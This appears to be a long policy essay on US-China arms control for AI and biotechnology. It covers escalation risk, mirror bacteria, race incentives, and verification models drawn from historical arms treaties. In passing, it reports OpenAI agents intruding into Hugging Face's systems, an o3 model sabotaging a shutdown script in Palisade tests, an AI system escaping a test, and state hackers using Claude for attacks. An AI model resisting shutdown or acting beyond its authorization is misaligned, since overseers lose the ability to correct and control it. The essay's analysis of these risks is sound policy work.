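For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, but nobody had publicly named a culprit, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and investigators had traced the intrusion to American servers, China would have had good reason to suspect the US government, which would have truthfully denied involvement but been unable to prove its innocence.

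Early warning systems have produced scares of this kind before. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers had a few minutes to check the radars, which provided independent information. The radars showed nothing, and the officers stood down. In a cyberattack, there may be no such independent check, because the evidence is in the compromised system and the attacker may have altered it.

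AI adds to the danger in two ways. It acts quickly, so an intrusion may reach something important before the two governments have spoken. Real AI-driven attacks are also becoming common, which makes the hostile explanation for each new intrusion more plausible. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, wrote in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August.

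Language models might also make a crisis worse if governments asked them what to do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five models play the leaders of imaginary nations. All five escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one ordered a nuclear strike. Those models are old and were playing a game, so the result is weak evidence about how a modern system would advise a real president, but it is some reason to keep the final decision with a person. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

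Neither side gains from a war that neither intended, so this danger is nearly symmetrical. The two sides can also reduce it with modest measures, such as a channel for reporting incidents. However, a state that attacks deliberately wants to be able to deny it, and "our AI did it by accident" would be a convenient denial. Honest reports do no good if governments never accept this explanation, but accepting it too readily invites abuse.

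### Pathogens that come back

In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in northern China and the Soviet Union, and within months it reached the United States. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because its genes so closely resembled those of strains from around 1950. If so, people in the country responsible were probably among the first to catch it.

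A contagious pathogen is therefore a poor weapon for a state that wants to survive its use, and a laboratory leak is bad for everyone. But the danger to each side is still unequal. A government could vaccinate its own people in advance, or trust its hospitals and border controls to cope better than its rival's. As in the payoff example, the side that expects to lose less has less reason to hold back.

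Mirror life leaves the least room for such calculations. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

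In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should. Adamala and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, were mostly concerned with mirror bacteria. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves before changing their minds. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. To make good antibodies, for instance, the body must first cut a microbe's proteins into pieces, and the enzymes that do the cutting mostly fail on mirror proteins.
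- A mirror bacterium would not need any special adaptation to people. Ordinary harmless bacteria can kill a patient whose immune system doesn't work, and against mirror bacteria everybody's immune system might work badly.
- Animals and plants rely on similar defences, so many species could be vulnerable at once.
- The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would have trouble attacking mirror ones, which could let them persist in soil and water.

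A mirror bacterium could not digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat. But the scientists said that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form, and that an engineer could give the bacterium the ability to use ordinary sugar. Their argument rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on general immunology, because they could not test all of it without creating a mirror bacterium. It may overestimate how well such a bacterium would grow in the wild. They thought that creating one was at least a decade away and would take a large investment.

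The case against building mirror bacteria is clear for rival states because they would give up so little. The medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell, and no country has a lead to protect. A government that built mirror bacteria as a weapon might stockpile mirror antibiotics for its soldiers, but it could hardly treat its forests and farmland. Restraint therefore looks like the better choice whatever the rival does. The remaining risk comes from people who are willing to die themselves, and a small group might be able to make a mirror cell once others had worked out how.

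Scientific bodies have since become more receptive to the warning. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Researchers who met in Paris and Manchester that year found it harder to decide where research should stop. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also be one of the largest steps towards a mirror cell. Some want to forbid making one, while others think a ban would sacrifice useful chemistry to avoid a distant risk.

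Chinese scientists are central to this. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou is one of the leading laboratories making large mirror molecules. Three of the 38 signatories worked at Chinese institutions, including Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, whose centre helped to write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists. Beijing has promoted those guidelines at meetings of the BWC. This suggests that Chinese officials would not see a rule against creating mirror organisms as a foreign invention, though promoting the guidelines is not a commitment on mirror life.

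### Dangers that mainly threaten the rival

Many military uses of AI and biology do not endanger both sides equally. A state that finds a flaw in its rival's power grid can exploit it without damaging its own grid if it has fixed the same flaw at home. Better drones or faster targeting help whoever has them. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attacker could hope to keep it inside the enemy's territory. For a government with the advantage, the danger to its rival is the reason to develop the technology.

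Booz Allen concluded from the Hugging Face incident and the tests of American and Chinese models that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch". The company would benefit from the spending, but its reasoning is ordinary, since an AI system that can compromise a test network for $168 is useful to a spy agency as well as dangerous in the hands of criminals.

Hacking is both a shared danger and a one-sided one, and governments tend to want to keep the ability while everyone else loses it. They might agree to keep dangerous models away from criminals while refusing any limit on their own intelligence services. Even that narrower deal is difficult when, as with Artex, criminals and state-backed groups use the same tools, because a government that benefits from hackers it doesn't officially employ will not be eager to take those tools away from them.

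### What leaders in Washington and Beijing believe

Chinese leaders have said they take the dangers of AI seriously. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can safely press the accelerator without reliable brakes, and in April Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. That September a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks.

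Sceptics in Washington point to the two governments' meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. China also clearly stands to gain if talk of danger slows the United States, which is ahead. Its existing rules for chatbots have concentrated on political content, which threatens the Party much more directly than it threatens anyone else.

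These doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that the Chinese warnings are false. A government that took the risk seriously but distrusted the forum could equally have sent the same delegation to Geneva. Xi and Ding were also speaking partly to Chinese officials and companies, and a leader who privately dismissed the danger would have little reason to warn his own Politburo about it.

American officials have also both played down the dangers of AI and warned of them. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the case for regulation, most recently in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in November, though he acknowledged there that AI carries risks. Yet his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help people make dangerous pathogens and called for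 tests of frontier models. In his remarks in November 2026, Bessent likewise took the danger seriously and treated American leadership as the answer to it.

When American and Chinese officials worry about hacking, they worry largely about each other's countries. Bessent complained about Chinese models. The Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concerns similar to those of Western agencies, according to Martin, but his warning was about American models.

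Measures that governments take to their own disadvantage are better evidence than speeches, and governments have taken more of them in biology than in AI. In May 2025 Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which mostly hurt American scientists. That September he told the United Nations that he would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with the help of AI. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires official approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research.

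But the same subject also causes hostility between the two governments. In April 2025 the White House published a page blaming Covid-19 on a laboratory in Wuhan, and within two weeks the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared first in the United States. Both governments evidently believe that a laboratory accident can cause a pandemic, and each believes, or finds it useful to say, that the accident happened in the other's laboratory.

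## Why a state may still prefer to race

A government can believe AI is dangerous and still refuse to limit it if it thinks a limit would leave its rival stronger. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case bluntly for the United States in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

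### The American case against agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think that people who propose arms control for AI misunderstand what AI is. States limited missiles by agreeing on a number and then checking it. But the same AI model can help a lawyer or a hacker, and an inspector would find the same machines in the same building either way. In their view, the real competition is industrial, over chips, chip factories, electricity and engineers, all of which a modern economy needs anyway. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* similarly notes that AI has no equivalent to the tonnage that naval treaties limited.

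Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They point to German violations of the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet record on nuclear weapons. They add that a state that stops working on a weapon to honor a treaty learns less about it than a rival that continues in secret.

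They argue that even if no one cheated, a slowdown would help whoever is behind. China trails in both AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

Their alternative is denial, which doesn't require Beijing to promise anything. The United States and its allies control much of what a country needs to make advanced chips, including the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this control will last another five to ten years, and they think strict rules on hardware, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people could extend it to the upper end of that range. In the meantime, they want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can.

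### Problems with the argument

Denying a rival chips requires some of the same information as arms control. Dodge and Hochberg say that no inspector could cap computing power. But to keep chips away from China, American officials have to know who buys them, where they end up and who rents them. An agency that did this well would be part of the way to checking a cap on compute, although it could tell little about what a chip is doing from where it is. Dodge and Hochberg concede that enforcement is currently poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

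One of their historical examples is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, under which countries shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good argument against an AI agreement that spreads the technology, but not against one that only limits it. They suspect that China wants the first kind of agreement from the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in July 2025.

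Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it plans to cheat. By contrast, Chris McGuire, another hawk, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks China is extremely sceptical of arms control and very unlikely to accept limits that matter (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). If signing and cheating were so attractive, China should have been keen to sign nuclear limits with the United States, but it has refused. Each account is probably partly right, since Beijing likes broad international bodies in which it helps to write the rules but dislikes binding limits on its own capabilities.

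Finally, some of the danger that Dodge and Hochberg describe comes from American AI. They cite a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important. But keeping chips from China does not stop American systems from resisting shutdown, and developing AI faster leaves less time to fix the problem.

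### A race that somebody could win

AI limits may be harder to agree on than nuclear limits were, because an AI race might have a winner. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Another thousand warheads would have changed little, so neither gave up a realistic hope of victory by accepting a ceiling. But if the first state to build superintelligence could stop everyone else from building it, that state would have a permanent monopoly.

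The prospect of winning outright before a rival can respond would also weaken enforcement, because a state that expects such a win has no reason to fear punishment. This is a serious reason to doubt that the nuclear experience carries over to the most advanced AI.

This reason to race depends on a monopoly being possible. The United States kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years after 1945. AI could be different if AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, because a small lead might then grow instead of shrinking. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, is at the centre of the current American argument over chip controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* of December 2, 2026. Nobody yet knows whether a lead would grow despite spying, copying and chip shortages. The possibility of a growing lead also gives the country that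 is behind a strong motive to seek an agreement, provided the agreement doesn't keep it behind.

### Chinese suspicions

China is unlikely to accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind the United States in AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) says that Beijing will reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*, says Beijing is convinced that failing to keep up would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return as a great power.

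McGuire writes that leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions during the Cold War contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An American commentator heard the same view from Party advisers and laboratory directors, one of whom told him that arms control "did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall, 2026).

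China also has an older grievance, the "unequal treaties" that its schoolchildren still learn about. After the First Opium War, Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanjing (1842), under which China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports, and later treaties took away China's control over its own tariffs. It is hard to say how much this history influences the officials who deal with AI, but the treaties are an obvious comparison for any agreement that lets the stronger party keep more than the weaker one.

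The same difficulty arises with nuclear weapons, where China's arsenal is much smaller than America's. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that effective arms control with China would probably require confidence-building measures by the United States (Zhao 2020, in *View From Beijing*).

A state may also suspect that a rival is using AI safety to hold it back. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. The column also reports that in July Xi called for AI to remain under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accuses Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

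Chinese suspicion of American motives has a basis. American advocates of denial publish their plans, and Chinese officials evidently read them, since the people whom the Townhall commentator met could name American bills by their sponsors. But it has not led Chinese scholars to reject talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of their views from around the time of the May 2026 summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow agreements on risks that both countries clearly share. These scholars don't speak for the government, and the summit gave them a reason to sound constructive,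 but they ask for reciprocity, which a negotiator could offer.

### Why a leader and a follower value the same cap differently

American critics say a slowdown would let China catch up, while Chinese critics say it would keep China behind. Both can be right because they are thinking of different agreements.

Suppose the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If both states accept a ceiling at that level, the follower catches up in eight months. If both stop where they are, the lead is permanent. If both continue at half speed, the difference in ability stays the same, but the follower needs 16 months to reach the leader's present level.

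To illustrate each side's incentives, suppose that for each month of lasting lead, the leader gains half a point and the follower loses half a point. Suppose also that an agreement spares each state a 10 percent chance of losing 30 points, which is an expected loss of 3 points.

A leader that expects to stay eight months ahead would refuse a common ceiling, because it would lose 4 points of advantage and avoid only 3 points of danger. The follower would gain 7 points. If the lead were only four months, the leader would lose 2 points of advantage and would accept. The leader's objection therefore grows with its lead, and in this example the turning point is six months. If each side instead stops where it is, the leader keeps its advantage and avoids the danger, but a follower that had expected to catch up has reason to refuse, because it gives up 4 points of advantage to avoid 3 points of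 danger.

Other agreements fall between these two and leave a smaller lead. The leader will accept a lead up to six months shorter than it expects without a deal, and the follower will accept one up to six months longer than it expects.

| Lead the leader expects without a deal | Lead the follower expects without a deal | Lasting leads both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 2 to 14 months |
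| 8 months | None | 2 to 6 months |
| 20 months | 20 months | 14 to 26 months |
| 20 months | None | No agreement possible |

A large lead by itself rules out only a deal that sets an equal ceiling. Two governments can still fail to agree on an unequal ceiling if they disagree about where the race is heading. A greater danger lets them reach a deal despite more disagreement. If the danger were worth 6 points to each side instead of 3, even the governments in the last row could agree on a lead of 8 to 12 months.

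Real bargaining would be harder, because each government gains by exaggerating its prospects and nobody can measure a lead to the month. The example also assumes that every month of lead is worth the same. If a long enough lead brought a monopoly, the months that secured it would be worth far more than the others, and a leader close to that point might refuse any deal.

### How large the American lead is

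Most recent estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. McGuire estimated eight months shortly before the May summit. Dan Wang estimated six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as American restrictions tightened. Earlier in the year, Stanford researchers had found instead that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead" (Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*). But their comparison also included research and citations, where China can do well without having the best model.

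The gap in compute is much wider. Wang estimated that the United States has about seven times China's capacity. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies. The figures are compatible because Wang's covers all the capacity China has, while McGuire's covers only what China makes itself that year. Much of the difference presumably consists of foreign chips, which is why denying China those chips looks so promising to supporters of that policy.

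The United States has seven times as much compute as China, but its lead in AI is well under a year. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) attributes this to three kinds of American help: smuggled chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In November, Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three at once. The lead in 2027 will be a fair test of whether denying China this help works, though Huawei, the Chinese company now supplying many of the replacement chips, may fill some of the gap.

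Chip controls also do little to stop existing Chinese models from spreading. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage serves those models too. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds Chinese policymakers more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in reaching AGI first. If so, China would give up less under a cap on frontier capability than Americans tend to assume.

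### What a lead can't do

Even a long lead offers little protection against an accident in the leading country's own laboratories, such as the one at OpenAI in July. It also doesn't keep the technology from the rival's spies. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign of attacks on about 30 targets. About four of the attacks succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg reasonably cite the episode as proof of Chinese bad faith, but it also shows that attackers can use the leader's own model.

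Singer (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that a dangerous model could help terrorists whether its developer was in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

A lead gives a state time to reduce its risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave selected defenders access first. Defenders could then repair software before attackers had a comparable model. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead to gain this kind of time and to have more leverage in negotiations. But a lead makes a state safer only if it uses some of that time for repairs and safety work, instead of using all of it to go faster.

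### Agreements between unequal rivals

Rivals have made agreements without being equals. In 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet that year they agreed to set up a hotline and to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

These examples are weaker evidence for agreement than they seem. Neither measure stopped the Soviet Union from catching up with the United States, and the two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Japan accepted an inferior ratio of warships in 1922, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Unequal rivals can fairly easily agree on measures that let the weaker side catch up, but a cap that keeps it behind is much harder to sustain, and the weaker side may comply only while it has no better option.

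### Pressure and talks together

McGuire wants to use tighter chip controls to bring about an agreement. He thinks they could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing, facing American systems it could not match, would then want limits on them and be afraid to cheat. Until then, he supports talks only about safety, with chip controls off the agenda. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes some experts who disagree and think that talks require looser controls.

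The plan has two weaknesses. First, it depends on Beijing coming to believe it can't catch up. If Chinese leaders instead expect Huawei to close the gap, pressure moves the two governments towards the last row of the table. Second, the plan explains China's interest in an agreement much better than it explains America's. McGuire himself says China would have little leverage. A government 24 months ahead would be tempted to refuse any major concession, and McGuire's "modest constraints" on American AI may not remove much of the danger.

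He is more convincing when he says that denial and talks can coexist. Washington can restrict chip sales and still tell Beijing about an AI system that has escaped from a test. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* likewise recommends both extending the American lead and building a data centre whose activities outsiders could verify. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss. Even R Street, which opposes signing anything, favours talks.

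### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts. Whether tighter controls will lengthen the American lead should become clearer over the next year or two. Before an agreement exists, there is only indirect evidence about whether China would cheat and whether anyone would notice in time. The only conclusive test of whether a lasting monopoly is possible would be for a state to achieve one.

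Other disputes would remain even if everyone had the same information. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use the best models for automated repression. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but a person with no such interest could agree. That person might accept a higher risk of disaster to keep the Chinese Communist Party from leading, just as a Chinese nationalist might to avoid permanent American dominance. Wanting to lead is compatible with wanting to go slower. Salib notes that by early October the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace.

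The worked example represents this judgement as the value of a month's lead. If a month is worth half a point, each state can tolerate a lead that differs by six months from the one it expects. If a month is worth 3 points, it can tolerate a difference of only one month, and today's estimates of the lead disagree by more than that.

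## How much monitoring an agreement needs and how much states will accept

Even when two governments have found terms that suit them both, in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by signing and then cheating. The agreement therefore lasts only if a state that cheats loses more than it gains. The loss comes later, because rivals deal with each other year after year, and a state caught cheating this year loses the benefits of restraint in the years that follow.

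### How likely detection has to be

Let R be a state's payoff in each period while both sides keep the agreement, T its payoff in a period when only it cheats, and P its payoff in each period after the agreement has broken down. The state values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the state cheats, the other side detects it at the end of that period with probability *q*, and detection ends the agreement for good.

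By cheating once, the state gains T − R immediately. If the other side finds out, it gets P instead of R in every later period, and the present value of that loss is δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if *q* times this loss is at least as large as the gain, which means:

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every period.

Take the payoffs from the earlier worked example, leaving out the disaster: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, with δ = 0.9. Cheating gains 2 points and losing the agreement costs 18, so a detection rate of about 11 percent per period is enough. At that rate a persistent cheater would last nine periods on average before the other side noticed, and would still come out no better off than an honest state. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

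| Change to the example | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Cheating pays 12 instead of 5 | 50% |
| Cheating pays 21 | 100% |
| The next period counts for 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 25% |
| The next period counts for 0.5 | 100% |
| Breakdown pays −1 instead of 1 | 6% |
| False alarms end the agreement in 5% of periods | 21% |

If the gain from cheating exceeds 21, no amount of monitoring is enough, because the cheater gains more than it could ever lose. A government that expects to leave office soon, or thinks new technology will make the agreement obsolete, gives the future less weight and so needs closer monitoring. A government that fears an unrestrained race needs less, because it would lose more if the agreement broke down. False alarms give states less reason to comply, because they may be punished even if they do.

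The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. If a state gains 39 a year by cheating, even a perfect annual check would not deter it. But if those gains build up evenly through the year and the other side can check and respond every month, a 16 percent chance of detection each month is enough. The chance of detection over the whole year is then only about 87 percent, but a cheater caught early loses the rest of the year's gains. Monthly checks would lose this advantage if the capability arrived all at once.

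Two officials can accept the formula and still disagree about whether monitoring is good enough, because they use different values of T. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

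### Why inspections can make a state less safe

The formula assumes that detection does no harm to the state being inspected. If that were true, a state that wanted an agreement could accept as many inspectors as its rival asked for, and fear of cheating would rarely prevent a deal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that states often refuse because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who can see that a base contains no forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it.

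The model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the watching state either offers to settle their disputes or takes an action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to work secretly on a weapon. Admitting monitors makes secret work easier to detect, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

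A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement resembles the detection formula:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one period's secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. The watching state could in principle offer all of S as a reward for compliance. G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheater, compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain.

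The security requirement is that the monitoring state prefers keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned. The more it sees, the harder the requirement is to meet.

The two requirements can conflict, as in the earlier example. The watching state loses 18 points if the agreement ends, so it can be trusted not to exploit what it learns only if doing so would gain it less than 18. Suppose that access giving certain detection would reveal secrets worth 30 points, and that the value of the secrets revealed falls in proportion to the chance of detection. Any access that gives more than a 60 percent chance of detection is then unsafe for the inspected state. If cheating gains a state 12 points, the agreement needs a 50 percent chance of detection, so both sides can accept access that gives a chance between 50 and 60 percent. If cheating gains 15 points, the agreement needs a 67 percent chance,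 and no level of access is acceptable to both sides.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Their model has no limit like the 21 in the detection formula because a single period is short and secret work achieves little in it, so perfect monitoring exposes the work almost as soon as it begins. The watching state can then respond just as it would have without an agreement, and has lost nothing by signing. This argument is less convincing if the watching state has let its own skills and factories decline under the agreement, which is one of Dodge and Hochberg's objections to a deal with China.

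When both states can arm, an agreement that depends on inspections requires each to open itself to the other. In the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a severe trade-off between transparency and security for either state is enough to prevent such an agreement.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

The model predicts that rivals can agree without inspections if a state's own intelligence is good enough. If it isn't, they can agree only on inspections that are reasonably safe for the inspected state. If no such inspections are possible, there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions on three arms races.

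Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence could not determine from outside whether the programmes had stopped. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

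Inspectors therefore needed to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In tapes captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all of Iraq's obstruction took place at such sites, and senior American officials saw it as evidence of hidden weapons.

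A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security, there would have been no Iraq war in 2003. This is harder to accept, because removing Saddam had been official US policy since 1998, and he did plan to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

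Inspection of land and air forces was possible. The Allies had imposed it on Germany after 1918, and both the British and the French thought it had worked. It had been difficult, since the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under cover of railway work and inspectors had to keep returning to factories unannounced. Britain would not accept similar inspections at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and France would stop believing the promise if inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

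The superpowers recognised this trade-off from the start. In 1951 the CIA concluded that stricter inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to learn a great deal about atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed country.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want such inspections of their own factories either. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could by then count.

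In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and moved around on vehicles, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The Soviet Union also built the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like it. A sensor at the plant solved this problem by showing whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals' objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

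The trade-off became milder partly because of an invention and partly because the Soviet government changed its mind. This makes the theory harder to test, because Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off by how severe officials believed it to be, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always complain of spying. They address this by using internal documents, which are better evidence than speeches, but they found few Soviet ones.

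The three arms races in which the trade-off appeared account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure is not an estimate of how much spending the trade-off caused.

### Which technologies make inspection dangerous

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how the trade-off differs between technologies and rates each one on two scales.

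Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. An agreement needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely a state uses the technology across its armed forces and economy. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one item will see a great deal else.

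Vaynman and Volpe cover 24 weapons technologies since the industrial revolution. Some changed so much that each counts as two cases, which makes 29 cases in all.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
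| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear material and chemical weapons. Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyberweapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953. Almost no agreements. |

Long-range nuclear missiles have been in the most favourable group since about 1970. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. Later it put the missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept flying from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation did as much as better satellites to make the agreements of the 1970s possible. The missiles had few uses, so monitoring them also revealed little about the rest of the armed forces.

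The purpose of nuclear material is harder to judge by sight, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are isolated from most other military work, so states have been willing to let international inspectors in.

Civilian and military biotechnology have always been hard to tell apart because they use the same equipment and methods. The field was small until the 1950s. Its civilian uses multiplied after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, and especially after genetic engineering began in 1973, while military use of biological weapons stayed narrow. An inspector in a company laboratory might then see extremely valuable discoveries.

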